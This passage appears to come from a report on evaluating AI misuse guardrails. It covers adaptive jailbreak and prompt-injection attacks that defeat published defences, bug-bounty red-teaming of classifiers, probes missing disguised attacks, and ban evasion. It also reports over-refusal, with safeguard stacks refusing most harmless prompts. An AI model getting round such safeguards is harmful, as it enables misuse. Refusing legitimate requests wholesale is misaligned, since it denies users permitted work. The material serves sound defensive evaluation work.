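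The same check matters for safeguards that do block prompts, because a block rate on attack prompts is evidence of protection only if those prompts work when the safeguard is off. On Llama 2, the other probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway. The pattern of successful attacks was almost the same as with no safeguard (a correlation of 0.97).

The table compares predictions from testing each safeguard separately with results from the assembled systems on Vicuna. The predicted attack success is the share of requests on which the attack beat every safeguard when each was tested alone. The predicted false refusals are the harmless prompts that at least one safeguard refused when tested alone.

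| Measurement | Predicted | Assembled system |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, all seven safeguards | 2% | 2% |
| Attack success, six safeguards without the guard model | 47% | 57% |
| False refusals, 100 harmless JailbreakBench prompts, all seven | 60% | 83% |
| False refusals, 400 OR-Bench prompts, all seven | 90% | 99.5% |

The first row can't show much about combining safeguards, because the guard model alone held attack success to 3%. In the second row, the best single safeguard let through 65% of attacks. All six together did somewhat better than that, but not as well as the separate tests predicted. Alotaibi and Ahmed also assembled four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

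They attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between safeguards, but randomness in the attack could explain much of it. With no safeguard, the attack succeeded on 74% of requests, and separate runs had a correlation of 0.62. By the formula, two runs would both succeed on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or about 67% of requests. Combining two separate runs this way would therefore underestimate attack success by seven points even with no safeguards to interact. The predictions for the four pairs underestimated it by a similar amount, seven to nine points.

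The assembled system refused 23 harmless JailbreakBench prompts that no safeguard had refused on its own. Randomness in the attack can't explain these false refusals, because no attack was involved. Both the system prompt and the method that alters the prompt change what the model generates, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. A team that added up the separate results would have badly underestimated how often the system would refuse legitimate users.

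The choice of attack made the biggest difference to the guard model's result. The guard model reduced attack success from 74% to 3% against one of the two attack families, which tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request. The other family tried a median of 24, and its success rate fell only from 22% to 19% when the guard model was added. A team that tested only with the first family would have thought that the guard model stopped nearly everything.

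These percentages shouldn't be applied to current products, though the testing method carries over better. Both target models are old and small, each attack used a single prompt, and all the harmful requests came from one benchmark. On Llama 2, the first attack family succeeded on only about 15% of requests without safeguards, which gave too few successes to estimate the correlations reliably. Even so, the attack success rate against the six-safeguard system there was 6.3%, compared with a predicted 1.3%. No attack got past all seven safeguards in 300 attempts, but that system also refused every harmless prompt.

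### Why a fixed attack set gives no upper limit

An attacker can try many attacks and keep whichever works best. If a test covers only some of the available attacks, the highest success rate in the test is a lower bound on the rate the attacker could reach. Running more prompts from the same attacks makes this lower bound more precise but doesn't provide an upper bound.

In an extreme case, a filter could block only the exact prompts in a public benchmark. The ASR on that benchmark would be 0%, but changing one word in a prompt would get it past the filter. The "3 ÷ n" bound doesn't help here, because it applies only to new prompts drawn from the same population as the test prompts, and an attacker can use others.

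One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's text filters blocked all 100 prompts from a fixed attack but none of 100 prompts from an attack that took the filter into account. The threshold was the same in both tests.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a much broader test of adaptive attacks, covering 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker places in material the model reads, such as a web page). Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Well-resourced attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In one comparison, human testers succeeded on every scenario and a fixed attack succeeded on none.

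A more recent study, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), found a smaller but still large gap. Defences with low attack success rates on fixed prompt injections had rates of up to 50% on adaptive ones. To save money, the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases selected as vulnerable, so the rate over a whole benchmark would probably be lower.

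*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that a model trained to resist a limited set of handwritten attacks may fail to resist new ones, even in the same scenario. Yet *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that several published defences had no adaptive evaluation. It recommends that researchers make their best effort to adapt existing attacks to their own defence.

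A failed adaptive attack doesn't set an upper limit on attack success either. *RAISED* (2026) tested its own defence with an automated attacker, but the attacker received no signal to tell better attempts from worse ones. The paper claims robustness only against fixed attacks and rightly doesn't count the failed runs as evidence of robustness, since a search may fail just because it is weak.

### Reporting success by effort

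An adaptive test can still show how much a particular kind of attacker achieved with a given amount of effort. For automated attacks, the team can report best-of-K rates for several values of K. For human attackers, working hours are usually a better measure of effort. The team can also express both kinds of effort as a single cost by adding wages to the price of model calls.

Suppose ten experts each spend up to 40 hours attacking a system. Three succeed, after 8, 20 and 35 hours, and the other seven use all 40 hours without succeeding. The team can report that 10% of the experts had succeeded by 8 hours, 20% by 20 hours and 30% by 35 hours. The three successes took 21 hours on average, but reporting only that average would leave out the seven experts who failed.

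The ten experts worked 343 hours in total, or about 114 hours per success. At $100 an hour, plus a total of $5,700 for all model calls, each success cost about $13,300. If attackers could make more than that from a success, the system may not deter them.

Some testers will leave early, and counting them as if they had worked the full 40 hours makes the system look safer. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a trial, corrects for this. At each success, it multiplies the share of testers who haven't yet succeeded by

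1 − (successes at that time ÷ testers still working)

If two of the seven unsuccessful experts had left after 10 hours, the share without a success after 35 hours would be 9/10 × 6/7 × 5/6, or 64%, and the estimated success rate would be 36% instead of 30%. This assumes that the people who left had the same chance of success as those who stayed. If they left because they were stuck, 36% is too high.

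If nobody succeeds in T hours, and we assume successes arrive at a constant rate, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3 ÷ T per hour, the equivalent of the bound for zero misses. For 1,000 hours, that is one success per 333 hours. But hours from different people don't simply add up. If an attack takes one person 100 hours to develop, 200 people working five hours each may never find it. The report should therefore give the distribution of hours per person as well as the total.

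The result also depends on what the testers knew and what help they had. The team should record whether the testers knew how the safeguards worked, whether they could see classifier scores, what automated tools they had, and whether the operator banned accounts after repeated blocks. It should also record how many different requests the finished attack works on, because an attack that takes 30 hours to develop might take only seconds to reuse.

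### Expert red-teaming of models with classifiers

Some of the most detailed public results on attacker effort come from Anthropic's bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a model with classifiers checking both prompts and responses. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field. They had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and could earn up to $15,000.

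Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. Nine reports contained answers at that level to more than six questions. No report contained answers with the full detail of an unrestricted model to more than five.

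The scoring may have overstated some of these partial successes, because participants often found ways to score well with long or general answers that were less useful than their scores suggested. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced the result to a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed that error.

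The participants had more help than most real attackers would, because they knew the system's design and could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. But the active participants spent an average of only about 26 hours each, so the result is weak evidence about what a skilled person could do by working on the system for several months.

These classifiers also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product. The researchers then trained a different version focused on chemical weapons, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In automated tests, the model with these classifiers blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the bounty participants never attacked this version, so their thousands of hours of testing and the 0.38-point increase apply to different systems.

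Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report both kinds of result for the same systems. They ran bounties on four designs, using eight questions and rewards of up to $35,000. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's on more than five of the questions. The intervals in the table are calculated from their counts, assuming that discoveries are independent.

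| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries (95% interval) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) | 0.036% |
| Final version with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) | 0.050% |

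The refusal rates are low enough for ordinary use, even if every refusal was a mistake. The evidence is weaker that each design was harder to break than the one before, because all four intervals overlap. If the systems in the top and bottom rows were equally vulnerable, there would be about a 15% chance of finding no more than one of their 14 vulnerabilities in the final version. The real uncertainty is larger, because one person's queries are usually variations on the same idea. The researchers also changed the reward structure and half of the questions between the earlier and later bounties.

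Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total on the final version, including time spent by many people who found nothing. The one person who found a high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours. A company that treated the total as the time needed to break the system would greatly overestimate its protection against that person.

The two-stage version also shows that a bounty result can be accurate for the people who took part but reveal little about stronger attackers. No participant found a universal jailbreak for it in 569,000 queries. Expert testers outside the programme did find one, although Cunningham and colleagues note that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

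Tests of Anthropic's newer models show a similar contrast. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an external bounty on Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The model also complied with none of an outside partner's single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with or without 30 public jailbreak techniques. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief initial test.

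Fable 5's classifiers send flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Its success depends on both how long an attack takes to develop and how quickly Anthropic responds, but hours of red-teaming measure only the development time.

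Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The company chose a wider safety margin for its classifiers because that model is better at hacking.

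## How much weight a guardrail should carry

A 4% miss rate may be excellent for a guardrail that detects scam messages but far too high for one that detects requests for help with a weapon. Whether a team can rely on its guardrail depends on how many harmful requests arrive, how often the model answers the ones the guardrail misses, how much damage an answer does, and what the company does about users whose requests the guardrail blocks.

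### From a miss rate to expected harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected annual harm from one kind of misuse as the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. When a guardrail screens the prompts, an attempt has to pass the guardrail and then get an answer from the model, so

expected harm = harmful attempts × miss rate × chance the model complies × severity

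The model's compliance rate has to be measured on prompts that got past the guardrail. Suppose a product receives 1,000 harmful requests a month, mostly for scam messages, and each harmful response causes an average loss of $800. In a test, the guardrail missed 8 of 200 harmful prompts, and the model complied with 3 of those 8. The central estimate is 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.375, or 15 harmful responses a month, causing $12,000 in losses.

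A team that budgets for the central estimate is about as likely to be too optimistic as too pessimistic, so it should use the upper end of the interval. The upper limit is 7.7% for the miss rate and 69% for compliance, which was measured on only eight prompts. Multiplying them gives 5.3%, or about 53 harmful responses a month. That is more cautious than a 95% interval, because both rates are unlikely to be at their upper limits together. Counting the harmful responses directly is better. Three in 200 has an upper limit of 4.3%, or 43 harmful responses a month, which would cost about $34,000.

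These intervals cover only sampling error in the test. The number of attempts and the severity are usually much less certain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They consider a model that can sometimes complete a simulated attack on a company network. Under their central assumptions, keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require access restrictions that cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. If the added harm scales with the starting figure, that 1.5% would become 7.5% at the low end of the interval and 0.75% at the high end. They chose most of the other inputs themselves and describe the result as illustrative.

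An average can also hide the difference between frequent small losses and a rare disaster. A thousand losses of $200 have the same expected cost as a 1 in 5,000 chance of a $1 billion loss, but few companies would treat them alike, so severe harms need a separate calculation and limit.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. The cost of a miss is the severity times the chance that the model complies, which is $800 × 0.375 = $300 in the example. Suppose a false alarm costs $1 in lost business and support time, and the product receives 1,000,000 requests a month, including the 1,000 harmful ones. The table gives the total monthly cost of both kinds of mistake at three thresholds, and its last three columns show how that total changes with the cost of a miss.

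| Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Miss costs $30 | Miss costs $300 | Miss costs $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 3% | 20 | 29,970 | $30,570 | $35,970 | **$89,970** |
| Middle | 4% | 1% | 40 | 9,990 | $11,190 | **$21,990** | $129,990 |
| High | 15% | 0.1% | 150 | 999 | **$5,499** | $45,999 | $450,999 |

If a miss costs $300 and a false alarm costs $1, the middle threshold is cheapest. The low threshold would catch 20 more harmful requests but raise 19,980 more false alarms, or 999 per extra catch, so it is worth using only if a miss costs more than $999. The high threshold is cheapest if a miss costs less than about $82.

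If the classifier's score were the true probability of harm, the team could skip the table and block whenever the odds of harm exceeded the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, which here is 1 to 300, or a probability of about 0.3%. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a study of filters for documents planted to mislead a model, identifies the weak point in this method, which is that developers calibrate the score at one base rate and then deploy the filter at another. If the score is calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, a value of 0.5 means only a 0.1% chance of harm in this product's traffic, and the right threshold is about 0.77.

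Default thresholds don't account for a product's base rate or for the costs of false positives and false negatives. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that two guard models, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, had their best F1 scores at thresholds near 0.1, well below the usual 0.5. But 0.1 may be just as wrong for a particular team, because F1 doesn't include those costs either and a benchmark's base rate isn't the product's.

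Google DeepMind made this choice for probes that detect requests to its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose thresholds by giving the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and the miss rate a weight of 5. Because these weights apply to rates, and harmless prompts are far more common than harmful ones, a single miss can still count for more than a single false alarm. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, a miss would count about 100 times as much.

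The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. It missed 8.6% of short attack prompts and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them. A threshold that works well on ordinary traffic can therefore miss many attacks from people who adapt.

A team can also send uncertain cases to a slower, better checker. When Kramár and colleagues passed about 8% of prompts to a larger language model, the weighted error fell below that of either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* adds a separate penalty for each referral, because otherwise a policy of referring everything might score best. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) counts delay as part of a guardrail's burden on users, but with a two-stage check, only the uncertain requests wait for the slower stage.

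### What the company does after a block

Suppose a guardrail misses 2% of harmful prompts and attempts are independent. By the repeated-attempt formula, somebody who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one prompt through. If the company closes the account after three blocks, that person gets through only if one of the first three attempts succeeds, and the chance is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 6%

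To reach the same 6% with a better classifier and no limit on retries, the team would have to cut the miss rate from 2% to about 0.12%. Closing accounts is probably much easier, but the 6% depends on three assumptions.

**The attacker has one account.** With five accounts, the chance of getting through rises to 26%, and with 17 it is back to 64%. Bans are hard to enforce. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a user who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. According to AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026), the user got around the company's checks for banned users with a second account, which OpenAI found only after police released the user's name.

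**Attackers can practise on other systems.** They can use another company's model, or an open model at home, without triggering any blocks here. Attacks transfer unreliably, but if practice raises the chance of success per attempt from 2% to 30%, three attempts give a 66% chance of at least one success.

**The formula assumes that attempts are independent.** If 2% of attackers have a prompt that always passes and the others have prompts that never do, an attacker's chance of success is 2% whether they get three attempts or 50, so the limit on attempts achieves nothing. An attacker who learns from each block does better than the formula predicts. If the chance of success rises from 2% to 5% to 10% over three attempts, the chance of at least one success is 16%.

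Closing accounts automatically also makes false alarms more harmful. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a customer who sends 100 harmless requests has about an 8% chance of at least three blocks. In practice, false alarms would fall mostly on a few customers, such as security researchers, whose work resembles misuse. A company could count only blocks within a short period, or have a person review the account before closing it.

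*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a milder response. A monitor tracks the stream of incoming prompts while the guardrail screens each one. After raising an alarm, the monitor escalates every later prompt in the stream, for example to a stricter review. A company could do the same with a single account's prompts, which would let a legitimate user keep working, though probably more slowly.

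The Tumbler Ridge case also shows that a correct flag doesn't settle what to do next. OpenAI's automated system detected the first account and people reviewed it, so a classifier with better recall would not have changed the company's decision not to contact the police. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's rule required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. OpenAI said it avoids over-enforcement because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns. It has since changed the rule and told the Canadian government that it would refer the same account to police today.

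### The AI Security Institute's five principles

In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* set out a process for deciding whether safeguards against misuse are good enough. It has five steps:

1. **State the requirements.** The developer turns a policy such as "users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" into a requirement that the safeguards must prevent it. The requirement should name the attackers it covers and any assumptions about them.
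2. **Write a safeguards plan.** The plan lists what stops people with access from getting harmful output, what keeps attackers from getting access at all, and what keeps both working over time. Guardrail classifiers belong in the first group and identity checks in the second.
3. **Document the evidence.** This can include red-teaming, tests on fixed datasets and automated attacks, on single safeguards or on all of them together. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or assess it.
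4. **Plan regular reassessment.** New jailbreaks can make safeguards inadequate after release.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.** The developer writes a justification and ideally shares it with outside reviewers.

The process applies to many kinds of misuse and leaves each developer to decide how much evidence is enough. Three months later, the Institute's staff and several collaborators tried to fill that gap with a worked example.

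### An example safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes cases based on a model's inability to do serious harm from cases based on safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes a hypothetical assistant that would be dangerous without safeguards, so its case has to be based on them.

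The claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds at most a stated amount, T, of expected large-scale harm. The case covers one route to harm and one kind of attacker, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer also has to argue that no other route would raise the risk above T.

To gather evidence, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps someone would take to cause harm. Paid testers then try to get the requests answered, and the developer records how many each tester has completed after each hour of work. When the system would have banned a tester, it notifies them and adds time to their score but keeps the account open, because constant bans would leave testers little time to look for weaknesses. The added time is based on how long a separate team takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

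The developer then converts hours into risk. If a is the expected number of attempts to cause harm in a year and D is the damage from a success, the risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer estimates R with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference has to stay below T. (The printed formula for the risk with no assistant uses the success curve for the unguarded assistant, apparently by mistake.)

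Safeguards lower the risk by making every stage of an attack take longer. Suppose an attacker would need 20 days to reach a 10% chance of success with an unguarded assistant, and getting around the safeguards adds 40 days. If half of all attackers would keep going for 20 days but only one in twenty would keep going for 60, the safeguards reduce the share who reach that 10% chance from 50% to 5%.

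The developer doesn't release the assistant if the estimated risk exceeds a threshold, T. After release, it has to improve the safeguards or, if necessary, restrict access before the estimate reaches T. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this and test the deadline by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example inputs, risk takes three months to exceed T, because attackers still need time to carry out the rest of their plan. If people could cause the harm within days, a month would be too slow, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

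After release, testers keep attacking the live system for as long as it is available. They can search the internet for new jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as real attackers might. The developer adds the new jailbreaks to the training data and updates the model and classifiers every 24 hours. Each discovery also changes the risk estimate, so the developer learns when the estimated risk is approaching T.

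### Objections to the safety case

Estimates of attacker effort may be unreliable. Car manufacturers have rated effort for years, and *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) cites criticism that the ratings are inconsistent and often unrealistic. Analysts interpreted one factor, the attacker's window of opportunity, very differently. Clymer and colleagues avoid some of these problems by timing people who attack the system instead of asking experts to rate the difficulty. They also want testers who are more skilled on average than novices, have at least the same resources and earn large rewards for success. This is a good way to estimate novices' effort, but it doesn't make the estimate valid for a well-funded criminal group.

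A single figure for effort can mislead as well, because finding an attack may take weeks while reusing it takes minutes. Smart-card certification rates the two separately, and a team testing a guardrail could do the same. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, other attackers face only the effort of reusing it.

Unknown attacks are harder to deal with. Testing can't prove that nobody will find a universal jailbreak, and Clymer and colleagues don't claim that it can. Their case requires the developer to notice the problem and respond in time, even if the safeguards fail completely. But the month starts only when the developer notices, so an attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret could have much longer. The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't increase the number of attempts. A widely shared one might well increase it, and risk would then reach T in less than three months.

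Almost every step also depends on judgement, from T itself to the number of attackers and the damage they would do. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, for example, surveyed 46 experts about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With closed model weights, safeguards against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of DNA orders, it fell back to 0.4%. The survey doesn't show how much of that fall would come from the jailbreak safeguards alone. The experts had also underestimated AI progress. Most thought no model would match a top team of virologists on one test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so within months of the survey.

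Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their inputs are highly uncertain but argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none. A written model at least lets reviewers see and dispute each assumption. Choosing cautious input values helps, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution produces false warnings and burdens developers needlessly. A reasonable test is to vary the least certain inputs across their plausible ranges. If the decision changes, the estimate can't justify a release by itself.

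### One team, three roles

There is no established standard for how much evidence a guardrail needs for a given role. The requirements below are inferences from the evidence on error rates, adaptive attacks and safety cases, and another team could reasonably set different ones.

| Role of the guardrail | Evidence the team needs |
|---|---|
| Sole barrier to severe harm | An upper limit on the miss rate that keeps expected harm below a written limit; long adaptive tests by skilled attackers; tests of bans and identity checks; a rehearsed plan for cutting off access |
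| One barrier among several | Attack success and false refusals for the whole system, with the guardrail on and off; an adaptive attack on the whole system |
| Logging and triage | Precision in live traffic; an estimate of misses from passed traffic; review times; written rules for acting on a flag |

Suppose the team in the earlier examples wants to use its guardrail in all three roles. At the middle threshold, the upper limit on its miss rate is 7.7%.

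The company wants to sell chemists a version of its model that never refuses, so only the guardrail would prevent users from getting help with a chemical weapon. The team guesses that 20 people a year would seriously try to get such help, and it closes accounts after three blocks. At the upper limit, each person has a 21% chance of getting a prompt through, so about four would succeed each year. If each person opened three accounts, about ten would succeed.

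Managers decide to accept no more than one successful attack in ten years. With 20 people trying each year, each person's chance of success would have to be below 0.5%, which requires a miss rate below about 0.17%. To demonstrate that rate, the team would have to test about 1,800 independent harmful prompts with no misses, and the result still wouldn't cover attackers who adapt. The team therefore rejects an open launch.

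The team then considers selling only to laboratories it has vetted. If vetting cut the number of serious attempts from 20 a year to one, an upper limit just under 3.5% would be enough. The current 7.7% is still too high, but the target is now realistic. The team would also have to test the vetting. Anterola and colleagues list what an auditor would need to know about access restrictions, including how often identity checks accept the wrong people and how often attackers take over legitimate accounts. Skilled testers would still need to attack the whole arrangement before launch.

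The company's ordinary assistant already refuses many requests for scam messages, so the guardrail is an extra safeguard. Of the 200 test prompts, 60 produced harmful responses without the guardrail and 3 did with it. To be cautious, the team compares the lower limit of the harmful-response rate without the guardrail (24%) with the upper limit with it (4.3%). By that comparison, at 1,000 harmful requests a month, the guardrail prevents about 197 harmful responses, worth roughly $158,000. It also causes 9,990 false alarms, which cost about $10,000.

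Then testers who revise their prompts attack 50 of the requests. They succeed on 25 with the guardrail off and on 20 with it on, a difference that could be due to chance. The team keeps the guardrail because its benefit against ordinary misuse outweighs its drawbacks, but assumes it gives almost no protection against people who adapt. The team repeats the comparison with the guardrail on and off whenever it changes the model or a safeguard. Shire and Kim found that a model update alone can change a probe's error rates.

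**Logging and triage.** The team also wants reviewers to find accounts that repeatedly misuse the assistant. The reviewers have 100 hours a month, and each flagged request takes two minutes to review. At the middle threshold, the guardrail would flag 10,950 requests a month, which would take 365 hours to review. At the high threshold, it would flag 1,849, nearly half of them correctly, and reviewing them would take about 62 hours. The reviewers could spend the other 38 hours reading a sample of the traffic that passed.

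The high threshold misses 15% of harmful requests, which is acceptable here because someone who misuses the product repeatedly will probably trigger a flag eventually. The blocking guardrail can keep its own threshold. The team shouldn't subtract flagged requests from its expected harm unless a reviewer acts before the damage occurs. If reviews take two days and a scammer sends the message within minutes, the flag helps only against that person's later attempts. Before starting, the team has to write down when a reviewer should warn a user, close an account or contact the police, and who decides cases the rules don't clearly cover.
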